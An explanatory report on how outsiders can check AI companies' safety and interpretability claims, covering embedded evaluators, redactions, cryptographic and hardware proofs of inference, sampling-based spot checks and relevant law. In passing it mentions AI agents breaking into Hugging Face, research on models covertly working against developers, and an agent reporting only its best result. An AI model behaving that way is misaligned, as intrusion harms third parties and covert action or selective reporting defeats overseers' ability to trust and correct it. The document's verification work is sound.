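| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and evaluation transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
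| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and records of flagged behaviour |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | A handful of models with their raw reasoning text, selected evaluations, and transcripts |
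| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, for monitoring, debugging and alignment | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |

Four of these five assignments are about behaviour, records and safety practice. Only Goodfire's has a published description that includes analysing model internals. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. It will therefore produce more interpretability findings that outsiders can't rerun, unless Goodfire or OpenAI gives someone else the means to check them. Goodfire's independence is also open to question. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

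Some assessors have the materials for a rerun. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers assessors model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. At Anthropic, the ban on seeing model architecture would hinder a rerun. A reviewer who patches an activation has to name a layer and a component, and the code shows how many numbers the activation holds. Anthropic would have to supply a tool that hides these details, or have its own staff run the experiment while the reviewer watches.

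If the reviewer has enough access, the procedure is simple. The company gives the reviewer the finding's manifest and files. On the company's machine, the reviewer computes the hash of the weights file, draws new passages, runs the command and checks whether the numbers fall within the declared tolerance. The published result could be one sentence saying that the reviewer reran 60 passages on the model with the stated hash and all 60 fell within the tolerance. This discloses almost nothing about the model, so the company has little reason to redact it.

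Broader assessments have fared worse. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, and it lists which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster, and said that this assessment was separate from the embedded-evaluator commitment. Readers have to trust METR's judgement because outsiders can't examine the redacted evidence.

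The reader also has to trust the company's choice of reviewer. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member beforehand, though Transluce takes no payment. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an Accenture business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Faculty directly for the work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

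The value of a check can also depend on what the reviewer is allowed to publish. Transluce isn't allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if it checked an OpenAI interpretability claim about such a model, the public wouldn't learn the result. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. A rerun would count as establishing it independently, so a reviewer who can run code depends less on the company's consent than one who can only ask questions.

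Reviewers in these arrangements have little time. Transluce has six weeks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated on site for a total of six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their report as saying that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Embedded reviewers who rely on agents in this way face the problems that Bai and colleagues found in their automated checker, and have less time to catch them.

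Companies sometimes ask reviewers to read the work instead of repeating it. OpenAI did this for its open-weight model gpt-oss, because testing how dangerous a malicious user could make the model required expensive fine-tuning. It shared its methods and results with outside assessors over several weeks, and their recommendations changed the final procedure. METR says its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report likewise relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. Reviewers who only read the work can catch a badly chosen control or an unsupported conclusion, which a rerun would miss, but they can't tell whether the code produced the reported numbers.

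### Proof that a computation took place

Attested execution produces evidence that stated code ran on stated weights, and an outsider can verify that evidence without seeing the weights. This replaces some of the trust in people with trust in hardware or mathematics.

The hardware version uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that its operator can't look into. The chip encrypts the memory, computes a hash of the code it has loaded, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer installed. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses this in an audit protocol. The auditor loads test code and data into the environment, and the model's owner loads the weights. The environment runs the tests, and the signed results go to a public registry. The owner doesn't see the test questions, and the auditor doesn't see the weights. The paper's prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama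 3.1.

Besides running benchmarks, the sealed code could patch activations, train a dictionary or apply an existing one, which makes secure hardware a good fit for interpretability. An outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that nobody with physical access to the machine has bypassed its protections.

The mathematical version removes the chip maker from the list. It relies on the fact that checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Suppose a company claims that multiplying the matrix W by X gives C, where

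W = (1 2 ; 3 4), X = (5 6 ; 7 8), C = (19 22 ; 43 50),

with a semicolon between rows. The checker picks a random vector after the company has committed to its answer, say r = (1, 10). Multiplying X by r gives (65, 87), and multiplying W by that gives (239, 543). Multiplying C by r also gives (239, 543), so the claim passes. If the company had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 553. For a matrix with thousands of rows this check takes a tiny fraction of the work of the full multiplication. Proof systems for language models use much more elaborate versions, in which the checker never sees W. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), for example, the prover combines rows of the hidden weights with publicly chosen random coefficients, after the weights have been fixed.

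Anthropic released a working system, FlashProve, in November 2026 with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider publishes a commitment, a 6.5 MB file that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof can run a verifier, which rejects a reply that the committed model didn't produce.

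Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the measurements for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters:

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
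| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Overhead against ordinary serving software | About 72 times per GPU, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

Proving a single finding is practical even with an overhead of 72 times, which would be too much for a chat service, because a finding takes few model runs. The result for feature 7203 needs 800. If each run used a full window of 1,024 tokens, proving them all at FlashProve's speed would take about two hours on one H100, or $6 at the price assumed earlier. Checking the 800 proofs would take just under four hours on an ordinary processor, and the download would be about 15 GB.

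FlashProve certifies only a model's reply, so it can't yet prove what an activation was or what the model would have produced with a feature removed. To cover the removal, the proved statement would have to include subtracting the feature. That adds little arithmetic, but it means extending the protocol and proving the new version secure.

The model that FlashProve certifies also differs slightly from the one that companies run. It works with whole numbers, always picks the highest-scoring token and accepts at most 1,024 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve handles only mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test in which none of 192 replies generated by ordinary floating-point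 software matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An agent that measured feature 7203 on a bfloat16 model would have to measure it again on the whole-number version before anyone could prove the result, and passages near the feature's threshold might cross it.

Other systems make different compromises:

- *Sable* (2026) produces proofs that an auditor can check for open-weight models. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 would leak a closed model's. At 800 proofs per finding, a company would reach that limit after 25 findings. *FlashProve-Next* avoids such a limit by hiding the weights behind fresh random values in every proof.
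- *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and links the layers with a chain of hashes. For a finding about activations at layer 12, a checker would need only the proofs up to that layer. The paper also includes a scheme for choosing which layers to check when the checker can't afford them all.
- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to every activation from a run and then reveal only those along one path through the network, with the weights they depend on. On Llama-2-7B the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an earlier system called zkLLM needed 388.3 seconds to produce its full proof. The speed comes at a price, because the guarantee rests on an assumption the paper calls separability and not on cryptographic assumptions. Revealing some weights each time is also awkward for a closed model.

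The lightweight method comes closest to what interpretability needs, since the activations themselves are what the provider commits to.

None of these proofs shows that an experiment was well chosen. In the acronym project, a proof would have certified the correlation of 0.66, because the code did produce it. An agent that reported only the best of 20 features could also attach a valid proof to that result. The checker would still have to read the code and the run record. A company could include the whole search in the proof, but no proof about a single computation can show that nobody ran anything outside that search.

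A proof also refers to a commitment to particular weights, which doesn't establish that a named product uses them. The company could commit to one set of weights for the finding and serve another to its customers. If ordinary replies carried proofs under the same commitment, users could tell that the model studied is the model that answers them. Anthropic has announced no plan to add FlashProve to its commercial services and describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact.

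### Experiments that the outsider picks

A company can also let an outsider choose a few experiments from a long list and redo only those. Suppose an agent ran 200 experiments on a closed model and 20 of them are faulty, meaning that a rerun would not give the reported result. If the outsider picks 20 at random, the probability that the sample includes at least one faulty experiment is

1 − C(180, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 0.89,

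where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all 20 picks come from the 180 sound experiments.

| Faulty experiments out of 200 | Chance of catching one with 10 picks | With 20 picks | With 50 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | 10% | 19% | 44% |
| 10 (5%) | 41% | 66% | 95% |
| 20 (10%) | 66% | 89% | 99.8% |

The method is good at detecting widespread carelessness but will probably miss a single bad experiment. If all 20 picks pass, the outsider can rule out 27 or more faulty experiments with 95% confidence, but there could still be 26, a fault rate of 13%.

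These odds assume that a rerun always exposes a fault. If the checker notices a faulty experiment only 77% of the time, about MechEvalAgent's rate, the chance of catching at least one of the 20 falls from 89% to roughly 80%.

Random selection is also as likely to pick a minor control as the main result. The outsider could instead insist on reruns of the five most important experiments and draw the other 15 at random from the remaining 195. If all 20 faulty experiments are among those 195, the chance of catching at least one is 82%. That is slightly lower than if all 20 reruns were picked at random, but the main results are certain to be rerun. This seems worthwhile for most findings, because a faulty control rarely does as much damage as a faulty headline number.

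The order of steps decides whether the sample means anything:

1. The company publishes a hash of the full list, covering the code, inputs and results of every experiment.
2. The outsider draws the sample, using a source of randomness that neither side controls, such as lottery numbers drawn after step 1.
3. Someone reruns the chosen experiments and compares the results with tolerances that were in the list from the start.
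4. If one fails, the outsider draws a larger sample under a rule that both sides agreed to beforehand.

Without step 1, the company could repair the chosen experiments before handing them over. Even with step 1, the sample covers only experiments on the list, so the outsider first has to compare the list with the automatic log.

An outsider can do step 3 alone on an open model. On a closed model, somebody with access has to do it, and the outsider learns little if that is the team whose finding is being tested. An embedded reviewer or attested execution would be better. Attested execution would also take less work here, because the company has to prove 20 experiments instead of 200.

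Spot checks of stored activations also rely on honest recomputation to expose wrong rows. The lightweight proof method is one way to keep the recomputation honest, because the provider commits to all the activations before it learns which ones it must reveal.

### What the law asks

The embedded evaluations depend on company promises. In the White House accord of September 29, companies again promised independent auditors or evaluators, but Tom's Guide points out that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see.

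Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for instance when it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can request access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code, and in principle that access could extend to the model's internals. The article gives other researchers no right to test models.

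The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which Anthropic and OpenAI signed, comes closest to a rerun requirement. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its chapter on safety and security, they should make their evaluations of systemic risk reproducible, so that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. They should also use independent external evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Both duties seem to cover an interpretability finding only if the company offers it as part of a risk evaluation, and the code of practice doesn't mention dictionaries or their file hashes.

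California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) requires disclosure, but it does not require that anyone be able to rerun an experiment. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer could truthfully report no involvement. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could matter if a company cited an interpretability result as evidence of safety and the result turned out to be invented. A developer that redacts a published document must describe the redaction and give its reason as far as it can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. That duty applies to the documents, so a developer could satisfy it after deleting the dictionary and the activations behind them.
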